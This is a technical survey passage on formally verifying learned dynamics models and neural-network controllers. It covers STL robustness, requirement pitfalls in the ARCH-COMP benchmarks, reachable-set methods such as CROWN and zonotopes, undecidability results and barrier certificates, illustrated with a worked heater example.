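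The "until" operator, U, can mean different things in different specification languages. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) defines φ U ψ to require that φ hold up to and including the moment when ψ becomes true. In LTL, φ may stop holding at that moment. The formula ¬g U g, "outside the goal until inside it", is therefore an ordinary reachability requirement in LTL, but no trajectory can satisfy it under this STL definition.

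STL is also awkward for requirements that count time steps, such as "comfortable for at least six of the first eleven steps, in any order". *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the steps at which a condition holds and compares the count with a threshold. Without it, an engineer would have to list all 462 ways to choose six of the eleven steps.

### By how much a trajectory passes

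Besides true or false, STL gives each trajectory a number, the robustness value ρ. Donzé and colleagues define it recursively, from the inequalities outwards:

- ρ(μ ≥ 0, t) = μ(x_t), the value of the function at time t.
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)), and for ∨ the maximum.
- ρ(□[a,b]φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b.
- ρ(◇[a,b]φ, t) is the largest value over the same interval.
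- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) is the largest value, over the same t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), m), where m is the smallest value of ρ(φ, ·) between t and t′.

For the heater's STL formula, the two functions at the bottom are 3 − |x| and 0.5 − |x|. From the warmest start they take these values:

| Step | State x | Margin to the unsafe set | Margin inside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
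| 2 | 0.95 | 2.05 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.24 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 2.392 | −0.108 |
| 5 | 0.486 | 2.514 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.389 | 2.611 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 0.311 | 2.689 | 0.189 |

Both margins keep rising through step 10. The "always" in the first half of the formula takes the smallest margin to the unsafe set, which is 1. In the second half, the inner "always" takes the smallest goal margin over four consecutive steps, which is the first because the margins rise. The "eventually" then takes the largest of these for steps 0 to 7, which is 0.189. The formula's value is min(1, 0.189) = 0.189, so the trajectory passes by about 0.19 degrees. The coldest start passes by only 0.081 and would fail by 0.024 with a deadline of 6 instead of 7.

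Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about ρ. The first is that a trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. The second is that if ρ is positive, every other trajectory that stays less than ρ away at all times also satisfies the formula. For the heater, ρ is at least 0.081 from every allowed start, so a real room also meets the requirement if its temperature always stays within 0.08 degrees of the prediction. By the error bound for this model, a one-step error of at most 0.016 degrees is enough to guarantee this.

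Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a robustness value of exactly 0 is ambiguous, because |x| < 0.5 and |x| ≤ 0.5 have the same robustness function. The value also depends on units. If the formula also limited the heater's power and the margin there were 300 watts, the robustness would be the minimum of 300 and 0.189, which would not reflect the power margin.

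Falsification tools search for the starting state with the lowest ρ. A smooth function is easier to search than one built from min and max, so several researchers have proposed smooth replacements for ρ. Chen and colleagues found that one of these can give a violating trajectory a positive value, so the search can miss it. Even the original ρ does not help find the narrow spike between 1.50 and 1.51 in the altered heater network, because ρ does not change until the search lands inside the spike.

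### Requirements from a verification competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural network control systems, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. Each benchmark pairs a neural network controller with a plant given by known equations, so only the controller is learned. The requirements would look the same if the plant were learned too.

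The cruise-control benchmark has one car following another. The lead car suddenly brakes, and the follower must keep a safe distance for five seconds. In STL this is

□[0,5](x_lead − x_ego − (10 + 1.4·v_ego) ≥ 0),

where x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the two cars and v_ego is the follower's speed. The follower starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the lead car starts between 90 and 110. The gap is then at least 79 and the required distance at most 52.28, so every start has a margin of at least 26.72. The accompanying sentence asks whether there is a collision, but the formula is stricter, since a gap of 50 at speed 30 violates it without any contact. The robustness value here mixes positions and a speed. If the prediction is off by δ in each of the three variables, the value can change by 3.4δ, so a margin of 26.72 tolerates errors of just under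 7.9 in each, not 26.72.

TORA is a cart on a spring that carries a rotating arm, and the controller turns the arm to steady the cart. Its four state variables are the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄. The first requirement is that all four stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The second is to reach a box within 5 seconds:

◇[0,5](−0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 ∧ −0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.6).

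The cart moves at a speed of at least 0.6 inside the goal box, which is 0.3 wide, so it leaves within half a second. A controller can therefore meet the second requirement without ever steadying the cart.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Gap at least 10 + 1.4 × own speed | 0 to 5 s |
| TORA, first | All four variables in [−2, 2] | 0 to 20 s |
| TORA, second | Reach the box for x₁ and x₂ | Within 5 s |
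| Unicycle | Reach a box around zero in all four variables | Within 10 s |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | Altitude difference above 100 ft | Steps 1 to 10 |
| Single pendulum | Angle between 0 and 1 radian | 0.5 to 1 s |
| Double pendulum, first | All four variables in [−1.7, 2] | 0 to 1 s |
| Double pendulum, second | All four variables in [−1.5, 1.5] | 0 to 0.4 s |
| Airplane | Sideways position and three angles in [−1, 1] | 0 to 2 s |
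| Attitude control | Never all six variables in the unsafe box at once | 0 to 3 s |
| Quadrotor | Bring altitude into [0.94, 1.06] and keep it there | Horizon of 5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed at most 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance | 0 to 40 s |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle; be in the goal region at the end | 0 to 6 s |
| CartPole | Position, angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero | 8 to 10 s |

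All fourteen requirements cover a fixed span of time, and those that require reaching something set a deadline for it. They are therefore safety properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition, like the heater's deadline of step 10, so the competition tests only safety, although the report labels several of them "reach". In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) made the same observation about real-time requirements in general. Logicians have built languages on this fact, such as Ouaknine and Worrell's Safety MTL (*Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*), which can express both "always" and "responds within a given time".

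The choice of specification language also matters for the quadrotor's requirement, which sets a horizon of 50 steps but no deadline for reaching the band. Written as ◇□ over a finite sequence, "reach the band and remain" only requires the quadrotor to be in the band at step 50.

### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A sound checker proves the formula it receives, even if that formula doesn't express what the engineer wanted. Even the competition's carefully maintained benchmarks contain mistakes. The attitude-control text describes an unsafe set that a rotating body must avoid, then adds, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Three of the tools nevertheless report a proof that it holds. For the fourth, the results table records a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the time until two aircraft meet falls by one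 each second in the text but rises by one in the printed equation. Sasaki and colleagues note that the benchmarks' specifications are still plain text and suggest a standard file format.

A formula can also omit a hazard. The heater's unsafe set concerns only room temperature. If the heating element can get hot enough to start a fire, no formula about x can forbid it, because the element's temperature is not part of the state. A hazard can also fall outside the time the formula covers. VerticalCAS starts 25 seconds before the aircraft meet and checks ten one-second steps, so its requirement ends 15 seconds before they meet. The docking requirement limits a spacecraft's speed for 40 seconds, but the spacecraft starts at least 99 distance units away and covers little more than 20 at the permitted speeds. The requirement is sensible for the approach, but a proof of it does not cover the docking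 itself.

Some formulas hold vacuously, meaning that they are true only because the situation they regulate never arises. Take the requirement that whenever the room is three degrees too warm, it must return to the goal within seven steps:

□[0,10](x ≥ 3 ⇒ ◇[0,7](|x| ≤ 0.5)).

The heater model satisfies this formula from every allowed start because its temperature never reaches 3. A room with its heating and cooling unplugged, where the temperature stays at 2 forever, also satisfies it. The robustness value does not show the problem. "p implies q" means "not p, or q", so its robustness is the larger of the margins of "not p" and "q". From x = 2, both the working heater and the unplugged one have a robustness of exactly 1. That is much higher than the 0.189 for the real requirement, but it only measures the distance from the trigger. An engineer can catch such cases by checking the formula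 on a system that ought to fail it.

A missing pair of brackets can change what a formula requires. In an example about a robot in an office building, Manganaris and colleagues write the rule against entering an occupied conference room as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual convention, □ applies only to what directly follows it, so the formula means "if the room is always occupied, the robot is not in it at the start". If the room is free for even one step, the formula allows the robot to enter at any time, including when the room is occupied. The intended rule is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

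Finally, the goal may lie where the model has no data. Suppose all the recordings come from rooms at least one degree too warm, and they fit x⁺ = 0.8x perfectly. The model reaches the goal from x = 2 in seven steps, and the proof is correct for the model. But suppose the real thermostat stops cooling once the room is no more than 0.8 degrees too warm. The real room then goes from 2 through 1.6, 1.28, 1.024 and 0.819 to 0.655, and stays there. A simple safeguard is to define D as the region the data cover and add □(x ∈ D) to the requirement. Here D contains no state below 1, so no trajectory can both stay in D and reach the goal, and the attempted proof fails.

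### From formulas to automata

Many checkers first turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as the trajectory progresses. Automata for infinite trajectories are called ω-automata. Manganaris and colleagues note that every LTL formula has an equivalent ω-automaton, but some ω-automata have no equivalent LTL formula. A common type, the Büchi automaton, accepts a trajectory if it visits at least one of its marked states infinitely often.

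Verification usually uses an automaton that accepts violations of the requirement. The heater violates ◇□g if the room is outside the goal infinitely often. A Büchi automaton for this violation needs two states, "inside" and "outside", with "outside" marked, and it moves to whichever one matches the room. On the trajectory from x = 2, the automaton is in "outside" for steps 0 to 4 and in "inside" from then on, so it does not accept, and the trajectory meets the requirement. For □¬u, the automaton has a state "violated" that it enters when the room is three degrees off and never leaves.

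The checker then runs the model and the automaton together, so the combined state is a pair (x, q) of a room temperature and an automaton state. As Donzé and colleagues describe model checking, the program analyses every possible path of this combined system. For a safety formula, it must show that no path from an initial state reaches "violated". For ◇□g, it must show that every path visits "outside" only finitely often, which requires an argument about progress as well as a set of states.

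## Computing every state the model can reach in a fixed time

For a requirement with a fixed horizon, a checker can compute the set of states the model can reach from any of the starting states after one step, then after two, and so on up to the horizon. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the model is safe up to the horizon. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the model has reached the goal by that step from every starting state.

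Computing the exact reachable set takes a lot of computation, because a network with m ReLU units has up to 2ᵐ on/off combinations of those units, and each combination applies a different linear map. Most tools therefore compute an enclosure, which is a simple shape that contains the exact set. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the model may never reach the states in the overlap.

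### Intervals

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each term separately, as in the crude check on the heater. For the heater network, f̂(x) = 0.8x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1), with starting states from 1 to 2, the unit's input x − 1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does its output. The term 0.8x lies between 0.8 and 1.6, and the unit contributes between −0.3 and 0. Adding the limits gives [0.5, 1.6] for the next state.

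The exact image is [0.8, 1.3], because the unit is on for all these starting states and the map is 0.5x + 0.3. As in that check, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, but it takes only about twice the work of simulating one trajectory.

### Lines instead of limits

The checker can keep the link by tracking linear functions of the starting state instead of numerical limits. A unit is linear on the set if its input cannot change sign there. The heater's unit is always on over [1, 2], so the method finds 0.5x + 0.3 and the exact image of the interval.

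On the second step the state x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.3] and the unit's input z = x₁ − 1 in [−0.2, 0.3]. The unit is now undecided: off for some states and on for others. CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, encloses such a unit between two lines:

- From above, the line through the two end points, here max(0, z) ≤ 0.6(z + 0.2).
- From below, any line max(0, z) ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1.

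CROWN then works backwards from the output. The heater's unit enters with the weight −0.3, so an upper bound on the next state needs the lower line:

x₂ ≤ 0.8x₁ − 0.3α(x₁ − 1), with x₁ = 0.5x₀ + 0.3.

With α = 0 this becomes x₂ ≤ 0.4x₀ + 0.24, so x₂ is at most 1.04. With α = 1 it becomes x₂ ≤ 0.25x₀ + 0.45, so x₂ is at most 0.95, the exact maximum. The lower bound uses the upper line and gives x₂ ≥ 0.31x₀ + 0.33, so x₂ is at least 0.64, the exact minimum.

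CROWN usually picks the α that leaves the least area between the two lines, which is 1 if the input range extends further above zero than below it and 0 otherwise. Here the rule picks α = 1, which gives a good bound. If the state instead lies in [0.5, 1.2], the unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.2 and the rule picks α = 0. This bounds the next state by 0.96, while α = 1 would give the true maximum of 0.9. α-CROWN optimizes each slope by gradient descent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness.

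### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The starting interval [1, 2] is 1.5 + 0.5a, where a is the coefficient. After one step the state is 1.05 + 0.25a, which is again the exact image.

On the second step, the zonotope method encloses the undecided unit in a band between the parallel lines 0.6z and 0.6z + 0.12. A new coefficient b gives the position within the band. The next state is 0.813 + 0.155a − 0.018b, which lies between 0.64 and 0.986. The upper limit falls between CROWN's 0.95 and 1.04 because the shared slope is a compromise between the slopes that suit the upper and lower bounds.

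Each undecided unit adds a coefficient, so tools must occasionally merge small ones, which enlarges the set slightly. Among the tools in ARCH-COMP, JuliaReach propagates zonotopes through the network, while CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of coefficients and can therefore describe curved sets.

### How overestimation builds up

Continuing all the methods from [1, 2] gives these enclosures for the heater:

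| Step | Exact, or lines with α = 1 | Lines with α = 0 | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 to 0.95 | 0.64 to 1.04 | 0.64 to 0.986 | 0.22 to 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.512 to 0.76 | 0.512 to 0.832 | 0.512 to 0.789 | 0.092 to 1.024 |
| 4 | 0.410 to 0.608 | 0.410 to 0.666 | 0.410 to 0.631 | 0.066 to 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.328 to 0.486 | 0.328 to 0.532 | 0.328 to 0.505 | 0.053 to 0.655 |
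| 6 | 0.262 to 0.389 | 0.262 to 0.426 | 0.262 to 0.404 | 0.042 to 0.524 |
| 7 | 0.210 to 0.311 | 0.210 to 0.341 | 0.210 to 0.323 | 0.034 to 0.419 |

From all these starting states, the temperature is within half a degree of the set temperature by step 5. The zonotope bound exceeds that limit by 0.005 degrees at step 5, so the method first proves this at step 6. The interval method first proves it at step 7, so it would fail to prove a true requirement with a deadline of step 6.

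In the heater model, each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps. But interval arithmetic can make even a well-damped system look unstable. While the unit is on, the true map halves the width of a set, whereas interval arithmetic multiplies it by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Suppose a stove adds half a degree at every step, so that the room settles at 1.6 with the unit on. After 20 steps, starting temperatures between 1.55 and 1.65 end up within a ten-millionth of a degree of each other, but the interval enclosure is 0.67 degrees wide and still growing.

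With several state variables, boxes lose further precision. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees and the starting states fill an upright square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the checker computes a new box at every step, the box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as the exact set, which is back to the original square after a full rotation.

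Joint unrolling avoids this loss. The checker treats k steps as one network that is k times as deep, and carries the linear functions back to the starting state. In the example, the eight turns cancel and the bound is exact. The drawback is that the network is much deeper. Shen and Chou compared joint unrolling with a stepwise method that passes a linear function and an error interval from one step to the next, instead of only a box. On an untrained model with three hidden layers of 96 units and a horizon of ten steps, joint unrolling gave slightly tighter sets, but the stepwise method was about 100 times faster.

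### Splitting

A checker can also split the start set into pieces and enclose each one separately. For the heater, two halves give intervals of [0.65, 1.2] and [0.9, 1.45] after one step. Together they cover [0.65, 1.45], which is 0.3 degrees wider than the exact image, compared with 0.6 without splitting. With n equal pieces the excess is 0.6/n. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting the start set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure from 91.94 to 27.56. The time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the pieces in parallel.

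Splitting becomes less effective as the number of state variables grows, since dividing each of six variables into ten pieces makes a million boxes. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, Shen and Chou needed 512 pieces to narrow the enclosure of the hand's horizontal position from 0.84 to 0.74. In 100,000 simulated runs, the position varied by only 0.48.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can split on whether a unit is on or off instead of splitting the set of starting states. On the heater's second step, states up to 1 leave the unit off and lead to [0.64, 0.8], and states above 1 switch it on and lead to [0.8, 0.95]. Together the two cases give the exact set. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every undecided unit, so verifiers use branch and bound, which bounds each case first and splits only those it cannot yet settle.

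Splitting into cases also finds the spike that 401 simulations missed, without guessing where to look. Three extra units add this spike to the heater network between 1.50 and 1.51. Plain intervals on [1, 2] give an upper limit of 437.2, which is sound but useless. Splitting on the three units leaves four cases. Below 1.50 all three are off, and above 1.51 all three are on and cancel exactly. The map is linear in each of the two cases between, and its largest value there is 3.2525 at x = 1.505, which is a real violation.

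### Continuous time

When the learned model gives a rate of change, the reachable set must include the states reached between time steps as well as at them. The usual tool is a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error.

The heater can be rewritten in this form. Let its rate of change be dx/dt = −0.2x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1), with one old step as the unit of time, and take starts from 1.5 to 2. With the unit on, the rate is 0.3 − 0.5x, so the solution satisfies

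x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (0.3 − 0.5x(s)) ds.

Picard iteration inserts a guess for x on the right and reads off a better one on the left. Starting from the constant x₀, one round gives the polynomial p = x₀ + (0.3 − 0.5x₀)t. The checker then bounds the error of p for all times up to 0.1:

1. It guesses that the error lies between −0.001 and 0.002.
2. It inserts p plus this error on the right. The polynomial part produces a leftover term between 0 and 0.00175, and the integral multiplies the guessed error by at most 0.05. The new error therefore lies between −0.0001 and 0.0018.
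3. The new interval lies inside the guessed one. The iteration thus maps a band around p into itself, which is enough to prove that the true solution lies in the band.

At t = 0.1 the enclosure runs from 1.4549 to 1.9318, and the exact range is 1.4561 to 1.9317. The state stays above 1 throughout, which confirms that the unit was on. If step 3 fails, the checker enlarges its guess or shortens the time interval.

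When the controller is a neural network, the analysis must also bound its output. Shen and Chou do this at each control instant by using CROWN to bound the output with linear functions of the state. They then hold the output constant while a Taylor model computes how the state evolves until the next instant. They give CROWN's upper and lower bounds the same slope, as in a zonotope, so that a linear Taylor model can represent the network's output directly and preserve the dependencies between variables. In their tests on a quadrotor with known equations, the interval-based tool immrax returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of runs. For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, their method computed reachable sets for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations.

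### What no method can do

A better algorithm might be expected to remove the overestimation altogether. For networks in general, there are proven limits. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with only four units per layer that are applied over and over, as a learned model is. Their question is whether any state in a given box of starts ever enters a given target box, which could be the unsafe set. The answer depends on the time limit T:

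| Time limit | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary (1,000 takes 1,000 marks) | NP-complete | A claimed violation is quick to confirm, but no known method always finds one quickly |
| T in binary (1,000 takes 10 digits) | NEXP-complete | No method is fast on every case, and this is proved |
| None | Undecidable | No program gives the right answer on every case |

The question is the same in the unary and binary versions, but difficulty is measured against the length of the input, and a few binary digits can describe an enormous horizon. Proving safety means proving that the answer is "no", which is just as hard.

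The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network has to store the whole tape in a few numbers. It does so in base 4, writing the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 0.484375. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. The gap between the two ranges is what lets a continuous network read the digit, with the formula

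lead(x) = 1 + 8·max(0, x − 0.5) − 8·max(0, x − 0.75).

To move along the tape, the network computes 4x − lead(x). For x = 0.484375, which is 0.133 in base 4, this gives 0.9375, or 0.33 in base 4, which encodes the rest of the tape. One coordinate of the state holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is scratch space.

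So far this imitates the machine only for numbers whose digits are all 1 or 3. A verification question covers a whole box of starts, and almost none of the points in a box have this form. The network cannot convert them first, since any continuous function from a box into the valid codes is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth coordinate to detect invalid codes. Before each move, the network calculates an error that is zero if the leading digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. For x = 0.6, whose first digit is 2, the error is 0.4. The fourth coordinate keeps the largest error so far, so once positive, it never returns to zero. The target box requires this coordinate to be zero and the machine to be in its accepting state. Some trajectory from the starting box therefore enters the target exactly when the machine accepts some input, so a question about a program can be answered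 by checking a network. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable even for a single known start, because it encodes whether a given program ever stops.

One objection is that nobody trains a network to simulate a Turing machine. Another is that the construction relies on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so in double-precision arithmetic a rounding error makes the stored tape unreadable after about 27 moves. Bournez and colleagues accept that their worst case does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. They leave open what happens for networks that never increase distances, but believe that these avoid the two harder cases.

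If a network's Lipschitz constant L is below 1, it shrinks distances between states, so all trajectories approach one equilibrium. A trajectory that starts at distance D from the equilibrium is at most Lᵏ·D away after k steps. If the unsafe states keep some distance from the equilibrium, checking finitely many steps is therefore enough to establish safety for all time. For example, the heater model has L = 0.8 and its equilibrium at 0. To find out whether a start in [1, 2] ever leads to x ≤ −1, only steps 0 to 3 need checking, because from step 4 on the state is within 2·0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82 of the equilibrium. Proving safety for all time is thus hardest for models that amplify small differences, whose enclosures also grow fastest.

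The theorem excludes only methods that are both always exact and always fast. Intervals and CROWN are still useful because they are fast, although they sometimes find no proof. Bournez and colleagues extend the NP result to smooth units such as tanh, with six units per layer and a tolerance on the answer. For neural ODEs, their results cover only discrete-time versions.

### How far the tools get

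ARCH-COMP 2026 is the most systematic comparison of current tools, although in its benchmarks the plant equations are given and only the controllers are learned. Sasaki and colleagues ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same hardware, but not every tool attempted every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved by four tools | 0.1 to 3.2 s |
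| TORA, stay in the box | Proved by three | 2.9 to 66 s |
| TORA, reach the box | Proved by four | 0.04 to 7.1 s |
| Unicycle | Proved by three | 7.1 to 10.5 s |
| Single pendulum | Proved by three | 0.6 to 4.1 s |
| Attitude control | Proved by at least three | 3.2 to 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | Proved by four | 2.3 to 33 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | Proved by two | 135 and 412 s |
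| Quadrotor | Proved by two | 33 s and 58 min |
| Double pendulum, first requirement | Proved by two | 67 and 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second requirement | Refuted by three | 0.4 to 5.6 s |
| Airplane | Refuted by three | 1.9 to 6.8 s |
| VerticalCAS | Proved or refuted, depending on the initial climb rate | Under 1 s |
| CartPole | Proved by one, from a smaller start set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | |

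The refutations are real violations. Numerical error can make a simulation wrong, so when CORA finds a violating run, it encloses that run with reachability analysis before reporting it. The VerticalCAS proofs cover less than the requirement, which includes every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools fixed one rule for the choice, either the middle value or the most dangerous one at each step, so their proofs hold only for pilots who follow that rule.

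Tools differed widely on the quadrotor problem. CROWN-Reach proved the requirement by splitting the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. CORA took about a hundredth of the time. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, but the limit is also very close to the starting conditions. A spacecraft at the nearest corner of the start set with the highest permitted velocity moves at 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 0.008 fails immediately. CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which raises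 the smallest margin from 0.007 to 0.205. The size of the margin therefore seems to matter at least as much as the shape of the limit.

CartPole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the requirement for a start set with 40% of the original width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

The solved instances were essentially the same as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes. All the controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units.

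Training can make a network easier to verify, and judging by the two navigation controllers, this is more promising than building faster tools. Both controllers steer the same robot, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the standard controller and 2.3 seconds on the robust one.

### When the dynamics are learned too

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) base a training method on this effect. They model the system as a fixed ReLU network and train a neural controller that must be provably safe for the first K steps. Chaining the model and controller K times makes a deep network whose bounds get looser as K grows, so they train in phases. In phase k, they divide the start set into a grid, use α,β-CROWN to bound the state after k steps from each cell, and continue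 training on the cells whose bounds touch the unsafe region. They also keep training on cells that came close to that region in earlier phases, so that the controller does not become unsafe again at an earlier step.

The training penalty is positive whenever the computed box overlaps the unsafe region. For an unsafe interval [a, b] and a box from l to h, it is max(h − a, 0)·max(b − l, 0). If the unsafe region after one heater step were [1.5, 1.55], the exact image [0.8, 1.3] would give a penalty of 0, but the interval enclosure [0.5, 1.6] would give 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105. Training therefore penalises a loose enclosure even if no trajectory is unsafe, which favours controllers that the verifier can prove safe.

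There may be no single controller that is safe from every starting state, so Wu and colleagues keep one that works for some of the starting states and train others for the rest. They tested the method on lane following and obstacle avoidance for a car, and on three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of the five other methods they tested. In simulation, the controllers also stayed safe for whole episodes, well beyond the verified horizon, but there is no proof of safety for those later steps.

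Shen and Chou apply the idea to the dynamics model itself by adding a penalty on the width of its reachable sets to the usual prediction error in the training loss. In tests on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the models had much tighter reachable sets and only slightly worse predictions. Such a penalty can distort the model, because the easiest way to shrink a reachable set is to learn a system that is more strongly damped than the real one. For example, a heater model with a slope of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.8 would be easier to verify but wrong. The small loss of accuracy suggests that this did not happen much in their two tasks.

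Their figures for longer horizons show where the method weakens. They compared the volume of the quadrotor's reachable sets with that of densely simulated ones:

| Horizon | Learned dynamics, discrete time | Learned controller, continuous time | The same, with 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

The discrete-time model stays within a factor of two. In continuous time, the enclosure became infinite for 42% of the trajectories, or 24% with splitting. The table understates the problem because its medians cover only the trajectories whose enclosures stayed finite.

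A planner can compute these sets while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou's planner samples many sequences of actions, computes a set that encloses the outcome of each one, and penalizes sequences whose sets are unsafe or too large. On a real robot arm pushing the block, it replanned about ten times a second. The guarantee covers the learned model, not the arm, and the hardware test was a demonstration that did not measure success rates.

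Another approach is to keep the sets exact and limit the computation. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) do this for systems where the plant model and the controller are both recurrent networks, which carry hidden numbers from one step to the next as a memory. In the heated room, this memory could represent the warmth stored in the walls. Zhang and Xu assume that the hidden numbers start at zero, although they say that the method extends to other values. For the room, this would mean assuming that the walls hold the same warmth at the start of every trajectory.

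The method represents sets as hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. Such a coefficient can record whether an undecided unit is on or off, which keeps the set exact. For the heater from [1, 2], the unit is undecided only at the second step, so a single on-off coefficient gives the exact set at every later step. A large network over many steps would need too many of these coefficients, so the user limits their number. The method ranks the undecided units by the area of the triangle between the unit's graph and the line above it, which is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the heater. Units with large triangles keep their on-off coefficients, and the method relaxes the others.

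Zhang and Xu compute the set of pairs (starting state, state at step t) instead of the reachable set alone. A checker can also use these pairs to find all the starting states that lead to a given target. For the heater network with the spike, the starting states that lead to an unsafe state after one step are those from about 1.5044 to 1.5056. An engineer can exclude this interval from the permitted starting states or collect new data there.

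## Barrier certificates, which prove safety without a time limit

A reachable-set proof covers a fixed number of steps, but many safety requirements have no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that the safety of a cruise-control system must not depend on the length of the trip. A barrier certificate proves safety for all time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and the sign of that number divides the states into two regions. One region contains all the initial states and no trajectory leaves it, while the other contains all the unsafe states. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the method in 2004.

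### Three conditions and an induction

For a model f̂ in discrete time, B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- On starts: B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- On unsafe states: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- On steps: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f̂(x)) ≤ 0.

These conditions imply safety by induction. Every trajectory starts with B(x₀) ≤ 0. If B(xₖ) ≤ 0 at some step k, the step condition gives B(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0. So B is at most 0 at every step, and since B is positive on every unsafe state, the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. Computer scientists call the set of states with B ≤ 0 an inductive invariant.

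For the heater, B(x) = x² − 4 is a barrier certificate. Starting states satisfy |x| ≤ 2, so B is at most 0 there. Unsafe states satisfy |x| ≥ 3, so B is at least 5 there. If B(x) ≤ 0, then x lies between −2 and 2 and the next state lies between −1.6 and 1.3, so B at the next state is at most 1.6² − 4 = −1.44. B therefore never rises above 0, and the heater model never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof applies the network only once, however long the trajectory is. The same function also works for the slow room that follows 0.99x.

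### Continuous time

If the model gives a rate of change, the trajectory is continuous and cannot go from B < 0 to B > 0 without passing through B = 0, so checking the boundary is enough. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) states the condition as ∇B(x)·f̂(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0. Here ∇B is the gradient of B, and the product is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory.

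The continuous heater follows dx/dt = −0.2x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1), and B = x² − 4 is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. At x = 2, dB/dx is 4 and dx/dt is −0.7, so dB/dt = −2.8. At x = −2, dB/dx is −4 and dx/dt is 0.4, so dB/dt = −1.6. Since B is decreasing at both points, no trajectory leaves the interval between them.

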